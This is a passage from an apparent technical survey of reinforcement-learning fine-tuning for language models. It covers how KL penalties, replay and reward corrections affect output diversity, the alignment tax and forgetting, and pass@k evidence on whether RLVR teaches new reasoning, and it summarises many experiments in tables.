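|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
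| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

The initial model had a PCMD of about 0.91 on PantryPlan, equal to that of an even spread over 11 solutions. The penalty preserved this breadth and gave slightly better accuracy than replay, whose PCMD corresponded to only 2.3 solutions. On MathIR, the same penalty left the model unable to solve most problems in eight attempts, and its correct answers were still nearly uniform.

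The size of β helps explain the difference. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of being correct by about 28. That raises a success rate of 10% to 76%, but a success rate of 0.1% to only 2.7%. A penalty that does little harm on problems the reference often solves can therefore severely limit the policy on problems the reference rarely solves. PantryPlan and MathIR also differ in other ways, such as the number of valid solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference's quality.

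The other problem types fit neither extreme. On Python problems, the initial model was also varied enough for the penalty to outperform replay. On graph coloring, every tested β gave a worse combination of accuracy and diversity than replay did.

These results conflict with the earlier sweep by Kirk and colleagues, in which larger penalties reduced diversity. The later experiments are better evidence for what a penalty does when training works well, because they match the formula and measure distinct correct solutions directly. However, they used a tiny transformer and a model with half a billion parameters, with programs to check answers, while the earlier sweep used a much larger model and a learned reward. Nobody has shown which of these differences reversed the result.

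### When the SFT model is already narrow

If an SFT model's outputs have little diversity, a penalty that keeps a policy close to that model can preserve only that little. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much diversity each training stage removes from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Olmo 3's developers published a checkpoint after each stage of three training routes that start from the same base model. The routes produce Think models, which reason at length before they answer; Instruct models, which answer directly; and RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

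The team generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and removed the reasoning before scoring the answers. The table shows the change in Sentence-BERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

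The Think model lost most of its diversity before reinforcement learning began. Neither the Think nor the Instruct route used a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so such a penalty cannot explain the final models' lack of diversity. Adding a penalty toward the SFT model would have preserved that model's narrow range of answers.

Some tasks showed large effects that are not visible in the averages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. DPO slightly increased diversity there, and in the Think route it did so on three math and coding tasks.

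The training data probably matters more than the use of SFT itself. The Think model's SFT data contained about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model started from the Think SFT model and trained on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. This recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so further SFT can make a narrow reference policy more diverse. But the datasets also differed in content and format, and no run changed only the number of source models.

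The SFT model in the summarization experiment was much more varied, perhaps because it learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts and summaries, presumably by many writers. This could explain why Kirk and colleagues found the main loss of diversity during reinforcement learning, while Karouzos and colleagues found it during SFT. The abstract of *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of complete outputs, which is another reason results may differ between studies.

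Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements, but only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The rest of the drop came from having fewer wrong answers. In story writing, the Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of their diversity, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero models kept nearly all the diversity, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

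Switching off the Think model's reasoning did little to restore the lost diversity of its answers on most tasks, though diversity rose slightly in story writing. Switching it off also lowered accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on a set of geometry problems.

### Changing the divergence

The usual KL penalty gives no direct signal about kinds of answer that the policy has stopped producing. Reversing its direction makes the penalty average over the reference's responses, which keeps training the policy on those kinds of answer.

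Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained a model built to write database queries in several styles. It used only one style after training with the usual KL penalty, but still used several after training with KL in the other direction. They also report that models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had previously solved.

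Their full method first samples the initial model's answers to every training question. On questions the initial model nearly always gets right, training keeps the policy close to those answers with a penalty based on either this other direction of KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. Harder questions have no penalty, so that the policy can explore. Li and colleagues report higher accuracy on math and database problems, with both single and multiple attempts, for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Because the method changes both the divergence and which questions are penalized, these gains can't be attributed to the divergence alone.

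Changing the direction also can't create balance that the reference lacks. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, in either direction, the best policy keeps the reference's proportions among equally rewarded outputs. In their experiments, neither direction reliably preserved diversity on its own. The database model kept several styles because its designers had put them into the reference.

### Changing the target distribution

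Another approach is to choose the mixture of answers that training should produce and adjust the rewards to match. GX-Chen and colleagues aim for an even mixture, using a reward correction that cancels the reference's bias toward some good answers over others. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many of the corrected runs produced both about equally often.

The results were weaker in open-ended chat. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to each test prompt:

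| Training | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| RLOO, a standard algorithm | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| Corrected reward, usual KL direction | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| Corrected reward, other KL direction | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The correction increased both the number of distinct answers and the score from a reward model not used in training. It did not recover the semantic diversity that training had removed. It also works only on answers that the policy samples.

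Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, so a reward of 1 for an outcome that appears 1% of the time becomes 100. This pushes training toward a mixture in which each outcome's share is proportional to its original reward. The KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only controls how close the policy stays to the reference. However, mediocre outcomes keep a substantial share. An outcome with an original reward of 0.5 would appear half as often as one with a reward of 1.

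Wang and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible step instead of directly adjusting the policy's probabilities. When the model is rewarded for reaching the target and penalized for each invalid step, all valid next steps converge to the same value, so the model can still produce several routes. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the only reward was for a complete valid path, so the method needs feedback on individual steps. The evidence again comes from a one-layer transformer.

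### Replaying solutions found during training

Replay, the method in the coefficient sweep, does not depend on the reference for its variety. Whenever the policy finds a new correct solution to a training prompt, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example, up to 16 per prompt. With *B* for the stored examples and |*e*| for the length of example *e*, they add the loss

$$L_{replay} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{e\in B}\frac{\log\pi(e\,|\,x)}{|e|}$$

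Each solution has equal weight, no matter how often the policy has found it. This breaks the feedback loop in which common solutions get more training and become even more common.

Averaged over the problem types, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised pass@8 by 0.337 and PCMD by 0.294 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.279 and 0.134. In an ablation with the smaller model, replaying solutions with equal weight produced 0.32 more distinct solutions per prompt in eight samples than replaying them in proportion to how often the policy found them. Accuracy did not clearly change.

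Other methods did better on some problems. GAPO, which gives more weight to rarer correct solutions in the current batch, raised PCMD on PantryPlan by 0.653. Its average gain across all five problem types was 0.225, compared with 0.320 for replay with MaxRL, an algorithm that emphasizes rare successes. The team did not tune the competing methods for this benchmark, which may have disadvantaged them.

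Replay cannot preserve a solution that the policy never finds. Sixteen examples are also few for the Python problems, which have 229 valid solutions on average. The method needs a program that can tell solutions apart, because a grader that checks only the final answer would treat every correct derivation as the same solution. Replay also adds little when the policy stays varied without it. In a single-seed test on PantryPlan with a 7-billion-parameter model, PCMD was 0.348 with replay and 0.384 without.

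## Language-model experiments on the alignment tax

Besides narrowing a model's answers, training on human preferences can make it worse at tasks that the reward does not measure, such as translation or reading comprehension. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. It can have several causes, and training the model to stay closer to the reference helps with only one of them.

### Three causes under one name

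The policy may *drift*, losing some of an ability the reference has as training moves it away from the reference. It may *inherit* a loss that supervised fine-tuning had already caused in the SFT model used as its reference. Or the anchor may *block* a gain by holding the policy near the reference's level on a task where training on the reward alone would have improved it further.

If *A* is the score on a benchmark outside the training task, the total loss splits into two parts:

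$$A_{base} - A_{policy} = (A_{base} - A_{SFT}) + (A_{SFT} - A_{policy})$$

The first bracket is the inherited loss and the second is the drift. Neither includes a blocked gain, because that improvement never happened.

To tell the causes apart, researchers could start every run from the same SFT model, with the same prompts and reward, and vary only β and the reference (base model or SFT model). They could then test the base model, the SFT model and every trained policy on the same questions. If a larger β toward the SFT model restores a score, the score had dropped because the policy drifted from the SFT model. If only a penalty toward the base model restores it, the policy inherited the loss from the SFT model. If a smaller β improves the target task, as judged by something more reliable than the reward model, the penalty was preventing that improvement.

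### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI ran parts of this experiment in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives benchmark scores for GPT-3, SFT models and policies after reinforcement learning. The table shows scores for the largest versions, which have 175 billion parameters, when each prompt includes a few worked examples. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining data |
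|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a statement) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning damaged some of the model's abilities and improved others. The model scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 below on translation, but 10 points above it on RTE. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 75%.

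The losses also seem to arise at different stages. On HellaSwag, the SFT model lost 5 points, and the policy after reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than the SFT model. On SQuADv2, the SFT model lost 4 points and the policy lost another 14. But in the 1.3-billion-parameter version, the SQuADv2 score fell from 58.9 to 46.6 with SFT and was 48.1 after reinforcement learning, so most of that loss seems to come from SFT. This reading is tentative because reinforcement learning did not start from the SFT models in the table. Those were trained on the labelers' examples 16 times over, while the actual starting models were trained on them twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

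### Why a larger KL penalty did not help

The remedy that worked was to keep training on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The team added this term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

The pretraining term rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text. The team set its weight, γ, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every training episode, which doubled the training time. As the table shows, this restored the SQuADv2 score and recovered most of the loss on DROP and translation. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the SQuADv2 score stayed 4 points below GPT-3's. Labelers liked the answers about as much as before.

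A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore performance on DROP and SQuADv2. In a sweep with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team used GPT-3 as the reference and raised β as high as 2, 100 times the default. This also caused the reward to fall sharply.

The penalty pulls the policy toward GPT-3, which had both abilities, but it compares the models only on responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, all of which came from OpenAI's customers. If few of those prompts resembled a SQuADv2 question, the policy could match GPT-3 on them and still differ from it elsewhere. The added term uses pretraining text, which is much more varied. It also uses the opposite direction of KL, penalizing the policy for making that text improbable. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the wider coverage or the change in direction mattered more.

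The project also found evidence that a strong KL penalty can block gains. Even with pretraining data in the mix, people rated the answers poorly at β = 0 and β = 2, and highest at about 0.01 to 0.02. Because people gave these ratings, inflated reward scores cannot explain the drop at β = 2. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes a similar trade-off in TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

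### Averaging the weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares a wide range of remedies and singles out a simple one, which averages the network's weights from before and after preference training. For each part *k* of the network, the result is

$$\theta_k = \alpha_k\,\theta_k^{after} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k^{before}$$

With a single ratio α for the whole network, lowering α from 1 to 0 reduces reward but retains more ability. Methods differ in how much ability they recover for a given loss of reward, and averaging did particularly well. The paper improves on single-ratio averaging by choosing a separate ratio for each group of layers to get the most reward at the same overall tax. This gave a better trade-off on the open models OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. Averaging with the SFT model should mainly undo drift, since an ability that the SFT model has already lost is missing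 from both sets of weights.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found averaging much less reliable. They mixed earlier and later weights for three models with 7 billion parameters. For two of them, even a small share of the earlier weights lowered performance. The third improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. The researchers suspect that the weights had changed too much during training for averaging to work well. It seems plausible that preference training changed the models in the earlier study less, which would reconcile the two results.

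### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

If SFT causes much of the loss, the choice of training method may matter more than the anchor. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models that could already follow instructions. They trained each model on one task, either with SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model or with GRPO, and measured the gain on that task and the average drop on others, including math and safety tests. The table gives both in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

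| Model | Training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval (following instructions) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
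| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO's advantage over SFT in limiting forgetting came more from learning from the policy's own current answers than from its KL penalty (β = 0.05), which SFT lacked. Removing the penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. SFT also forgot much less when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. Writing them all once, before training, gave less protection.

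Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion without using a KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, then compared SFT and reinforcement learning models that performed equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on six older benchmarks, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after math training.

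To find out what predicts forgetting, they turned to a network small enough to train many times. It learned to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were equally right. Forgetting meant getting worse at recognizing clothes, which the network had learned earlier. The best predictor was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

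where π₀ is the original model. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, across both training methods. The other direction of KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the first measure explained 71%.

This correlation need not be causal, so Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an intervention to test it. For the small network, they calculated which fully correct labeling was closest to the original network's behavior and used it for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In this setting at least, SFT's usual disadvantage came from its training labels.

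They also prove that under idealized conditions, with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence from its starting point. If the policy can be any distribution, this is the filtered model described earlier. However, the diversity experiments showed that real training often ends on a narrower set of answers. "RL's razor" is therefore better read as a claim that RL tends to stay closer to its starting point than SFT does than as a description of where training ends.

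The theorem also suggests how gaps in coverage could raise the tax. The rarer a correct answer is in the starting model, the further away the nearest always-correct policy is, so the model should forget more during reinforcement learning. A simulation by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves, and reinforcement learning preserved the old knowledge only when the policy started fairly near the new task's curve.

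The same team doubts that divergence fully explains forgetting. In their two smallest models, divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with the drop on other tasks, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, SFT on another model's answers produced a larger divergence than SFT on Llama's own answers (48 against 39) but a smaller drop (29 points against 35). Pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation. SFT on Countdown produced divergences of about 800 to 1,250, compared with at most 61 on the other two tasks, but the drops were similar. Divergence may therefore be more useful as a warning sign within one task than for comparing forgetting across tasks.

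### Restricting the updates or the data

A KL penalty limits how far a policy's outputs move. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead limit the direction in which its weights move. They compute gradients on a few small datasets that represent general abilities, then remove the part of each safety update that lies along those gradients. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the protected directions, the safety gradient *g* becomes

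$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$$

For example, if *g* is (3, 4) and the protected direction is the first axis, the new gradient is (0, 4). A small enough step using this gradient leaves the losses on the protected datasets almost unchanged.

In training that applied SFT and then DPO, the method raised the average performance gain from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. The evaluation covers safety as well as general ability, so these averages don't measure the tax alone. The method protects only abilities that its small datasets represent, and because it removes helpful changes along with harmful ones, it could block gains in those abilities. Sun and colleagues present conflicting gradients as one cause of the tax, alongside others such as poor data and badly calibrated refusals.

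Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, look for the cause in the preference data used for DPO. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, they calculate how strongly the reference policy already favors one over the other:

$$\Delta p_{ref} = \frac{\log\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}{|y_l|}$$

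where |*y*| is the length in tokens. They argue that a large positive margin leaves little to learn, while a large negative one forces the model to overturn a strong habit. Both lead to weight changes that can damage other abilities.

When they sorted the pairs into groups by this risk and trained on each group, the loss of general ability rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 0.84 in the fourth. The gain in preference accuracy stayed between 3.3 and 4.0 points, with no such trend. Their full method also avoids pairs with very different lengths and pairs whose vocabulary closely resembles that of general-ability data.

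The same preference pair can be risky under one reference and safe under another, so choosing the reference is part of selecting the data. If the reference has a gap and strongly favors the rejected response, the pair gets a high risk score even though it may be one of the few that teach the missing behavior. Removing that pair would barely change an average preference score.

### Whether the tax is general

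A benchmark average can hide forgetting when a model loses some answers and gains others. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared answers question by question for almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks. They counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. With *k* answer choices and accuracies $a_{pre}$ and $a_{post}$, the correction is

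$$F_{chance} = \frac{1-a_{pre}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{post})$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-choice test is 70% both before and after training, even though 12% of answers changed from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Subtracting a 3-point correction for guessing from the 12% that became wrong gives an estimate of 9% for real forgetting.

The results varied with both the subject and the training stage:

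| Training | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or math | Low to moderate | Limited |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in math |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | Moderate to large, mainly in math and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
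| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Some of this forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format. For example, models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program. The team also saw similar patterns for SFT and reinforcement learning, whereas the controlled comparisons found differences. But it studied mostly released models, which differed in the size and breadth of their training data as well as in training method.

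Other evidence counts against a general tax on knowledge. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models to identify medical codes from memory. DeepSeek-V3 got 54% right, compared with 78% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. When prompted to work down through the hierarchy of codes, the models scored 72% and 79% respectively. Much of the knowledge was evidently present in DeepSeek-V3 but hard to retrieve.

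Those two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the team also ran a controlled test. It trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on obscure facts that the model didn't know, then tested it on common facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts. The training and test facts involved different kinds of relation. Reinforcement learning raised recall from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same facts raised it to 0.96%. Repeated SFT on the model's own fresh, correct answers raised it to 9.6%, which again suggests that it helps to learn from the model's current answers.

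This shows that reinforcement learning can improve access to knowledge, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, because the test included only facts the model had previously got wrong and so couldn't detect losses. Together with the question-by-question results, this finding suggests that the tax depends on the task and the training stage, and that some apparent losses are failures to retrieve what the model still knows.

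### Base model or SFT model as the reference

In principle, the choice of reference model determines which ability losses the penalty preserves. A penalty toward the SFT model protects its skill at following instructions, but also preserves any damage from SFT. A penalty toward the base model favors the abilities the model had before SFT, but also discourages instruction following, which the base model does poorly. Resetting the reference during training would add another risk because any drift in one stage becomes part of the reference for the next.

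The InstructGPT project tried both the SFT model and GPT-3 as the reference in the penalty. With either one, a large β reduced the reward without fully restoring performance on DROP or SQuADv2. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying only the reference, but the project reported results on only two benchmarks and applied the penalty only to customers' prompts.

None of the three later comparisons tested whether a penalty toward the base model restores what an SFT model has lost. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and Chen and colleagues removed theirs without trying a different reference. Harmon and colleagues compared training that started from base models with training that started from instruction-tuned ones, but the data also differed, and changing the starting model is not the same as changing the reference. A test of the base model as reference should apply the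 penalty to prompts from the damaged tasks, because even a capable reference may offer little protection on prompts where it is not used.

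## Language-model experiments on reaching answers the base model rarely gives

When RLVR raises a model's score, it may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may only have made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. To tell which, researchers need to know what the base model can solve given many attempts, and most measure this with pass@k.

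### What pass@k can show

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| k | pass@k of the base model | pass@k of the trained model |
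|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model scores far higher at k = 1, but the base model scores higher at k = 256 because it can solve both problems. Training made the model reliable on one problem but left it unable to solve the other. If training had instead taught the model to solve a problem the base model had no realistic chance of solving, the trained model would have kept an advantage on that problem at large k.

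Lucky guesses inflate the score as *k* grows. Every answer in the AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guessing uniformly at random from this range would give a 23% chance of hitting a problem's answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Language models don't guess uniformly, so their rate could be higher or lower. Programming problems are less prone to this, because a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests.

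No finite number of failed attempts, including the 8,192 discussed earlier, can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate that after 256 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Many tests also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a combined probability of 95% in most of the experiments below. This can exclude answers that are inside the base model's support.

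Finally, a model can reach a correct answer through wrong reasoning. Suppose only one in five of the base model's correct answers in the example above rests on sound reasoning. The model then produces a sound solution in 0.4% of attempts, and counting only those solutions lowers its pass@256 from 99% to 64%.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models had higher pass@*k* at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems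 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

On the 2024 AIME, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. In a second test, which measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model, they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write. This test covered only two problems, so it adds little to the first.

To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's lead on the problems they read,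 although the AIME sample is tiny.

Lower variety in the trained model's responses explains part of the loss. When the team raised its sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 responses per training prompt instead of 8 also helped a little. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of the six tested, the trained model's pass@1 stayed at least about 43 points below the base model's pass@256, so these runs also fell far short of making the base model's occasional successes reliable.

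Distillation, in which a model trains on another model's responses, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, clearly beat its base model across the whole range of *k*. This shows that a small network can have abilities its base model didn't display, so its size was not what limited RLVR.

### Replies from longer training and from checking the reasoning

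A team at NVIDIA argued in the ProRL paper (2025) that long training with reference resets can expand the range of problems a model can solve. A companion report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems for about 16,000 GPU hours. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

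The companion report gives average scores but no results at large *k*, so it's unclear whether the starting model could have solved the same problems given many attempts. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting. The starting model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in the wrong kind of marker, and it solved them well after training. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress during training. Liu and colleagues suspected that it lacked the necessary skills or knowledge and suggested fine-tuning on additional data to get it started.

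Another reply is to judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. Cai and colleagues cite work by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who conclude that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning when measured this way. Changing the measure can reverse a comparison with the base model if the base model reaches many of its answers by luck, as in the one-in-five example. Wen, Liu and colleagues' conclusion conflicts less with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues than it seems to. Those checks tested whether a model had *any* sound solution among many attempts, and a model can pass even if most of its correct answers rest on bad reasoning. RLVR could therefore make sound reasoning much more common without making it possible for the first time.

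### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to push models past their starting range with a small amount of outside help. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample each training problem up to 256 times and note when the first correct answer appears. Problems that need more than 32 attempts count as "Frontier", and those still unsolved after 256 count as "Beyond".
2. Ask a teacher model for worked solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, and fine-tune the model on them.
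3. Run RLVR on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but enough easier ones to produce some successes.

The second step addresses groups in which every response failed, which give GRPO no reward signal. The team ran three rounds on each of five models and compared the results with ordinary RLVR. The table shows pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

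| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Teacher solutions and RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. Ordinary RLVR's effect ranged from a loss of 18.2 points for Llama on MATH500 to a gain of 24.4 for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, where it beat the new method. This is evidence against the claim that RLVR always narrows what a model can solve.

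Across all five models, the number of problems unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The method solved 226 of the 538 but failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

Some of the starting scores look too low to represent what the models could do. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME and 12.2% of the 2025 AIME in 256 attempts. In the token-replacement experiment described below, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 68.3% with the same number of attempts on four years of the AIME, including those two. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model, but a short limit on response length or trouble with the answer format could also produce the gap. Training that fixed either problem would look like new reasoning ability. The pass@1 results also need caution, because the paper gives both 63.9% and 46.1% for the same trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

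### Whether the gain comes from training or from the teacher

Cai and colleagues added teacher solutions and a new selection of training problems at the same time. Their comparison includes no model that learned from the teacher's solutions without RLVR, and none that used the new selection without the teacher. We therefore can't tell how much of the 9.8 points came from each ingredient. The lack of a model without RLVR matters because distillation alone can raise pass@k.

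An experiment with Q, a programming language with little public code, comes closer to separating them. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) placed two solved examples, drawn from a bank of 50, before some training prompts. At first about half the prompts had examples, and the share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. The model saw no examples in the final test, except in the second row below.

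| Method | Valid Q code | Average share of tests passed | Problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RLVR | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| No RLVR, examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with examples early in training | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

With examples alone, the model solved almost no problems, and GRPO alone mostly taught it to write valid code. With both, it solved more than five times as many problems as with GRPO alone, probably because the examples made some early attempts succeed and GRPO could then reinforce them. For instance, if the examples raised the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight responses would rise from 0.8% to 34%.

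This experiment doesn't measure everything the examples could teach, because the model reads two of them in a prompt instead of being fine-tuned on all 50. When used with RLOO instead of GRPO, the method lowered success on a matrix-manipulation task from 8.7% to 1.7%.

Still, the Q results are hard to attribute to the outside data or RLVR alone. The data supplied successful examples that the model could hardly find itself, and RLVR turned them into a skill that persisted without the examples. The gain in the curriculum experiment probably has a similar explanation. If so, it is evidence that designers can easily fill a gap in coverage, but not that the reward alone can overcome one.

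### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

An answer can be rare because the base model makes a few bad choices along the way. If a solution depends on ten decisions and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. Raising the accuracy of each decision to 80% raises the success rate to 10.7%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for such decisions by combining a base model with its RLVR-trained version during generation. At each step, if both models had the same most likely next token, the combined system sampled a token from the base model. Otherwise, it used the trained model's most likely token. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions.

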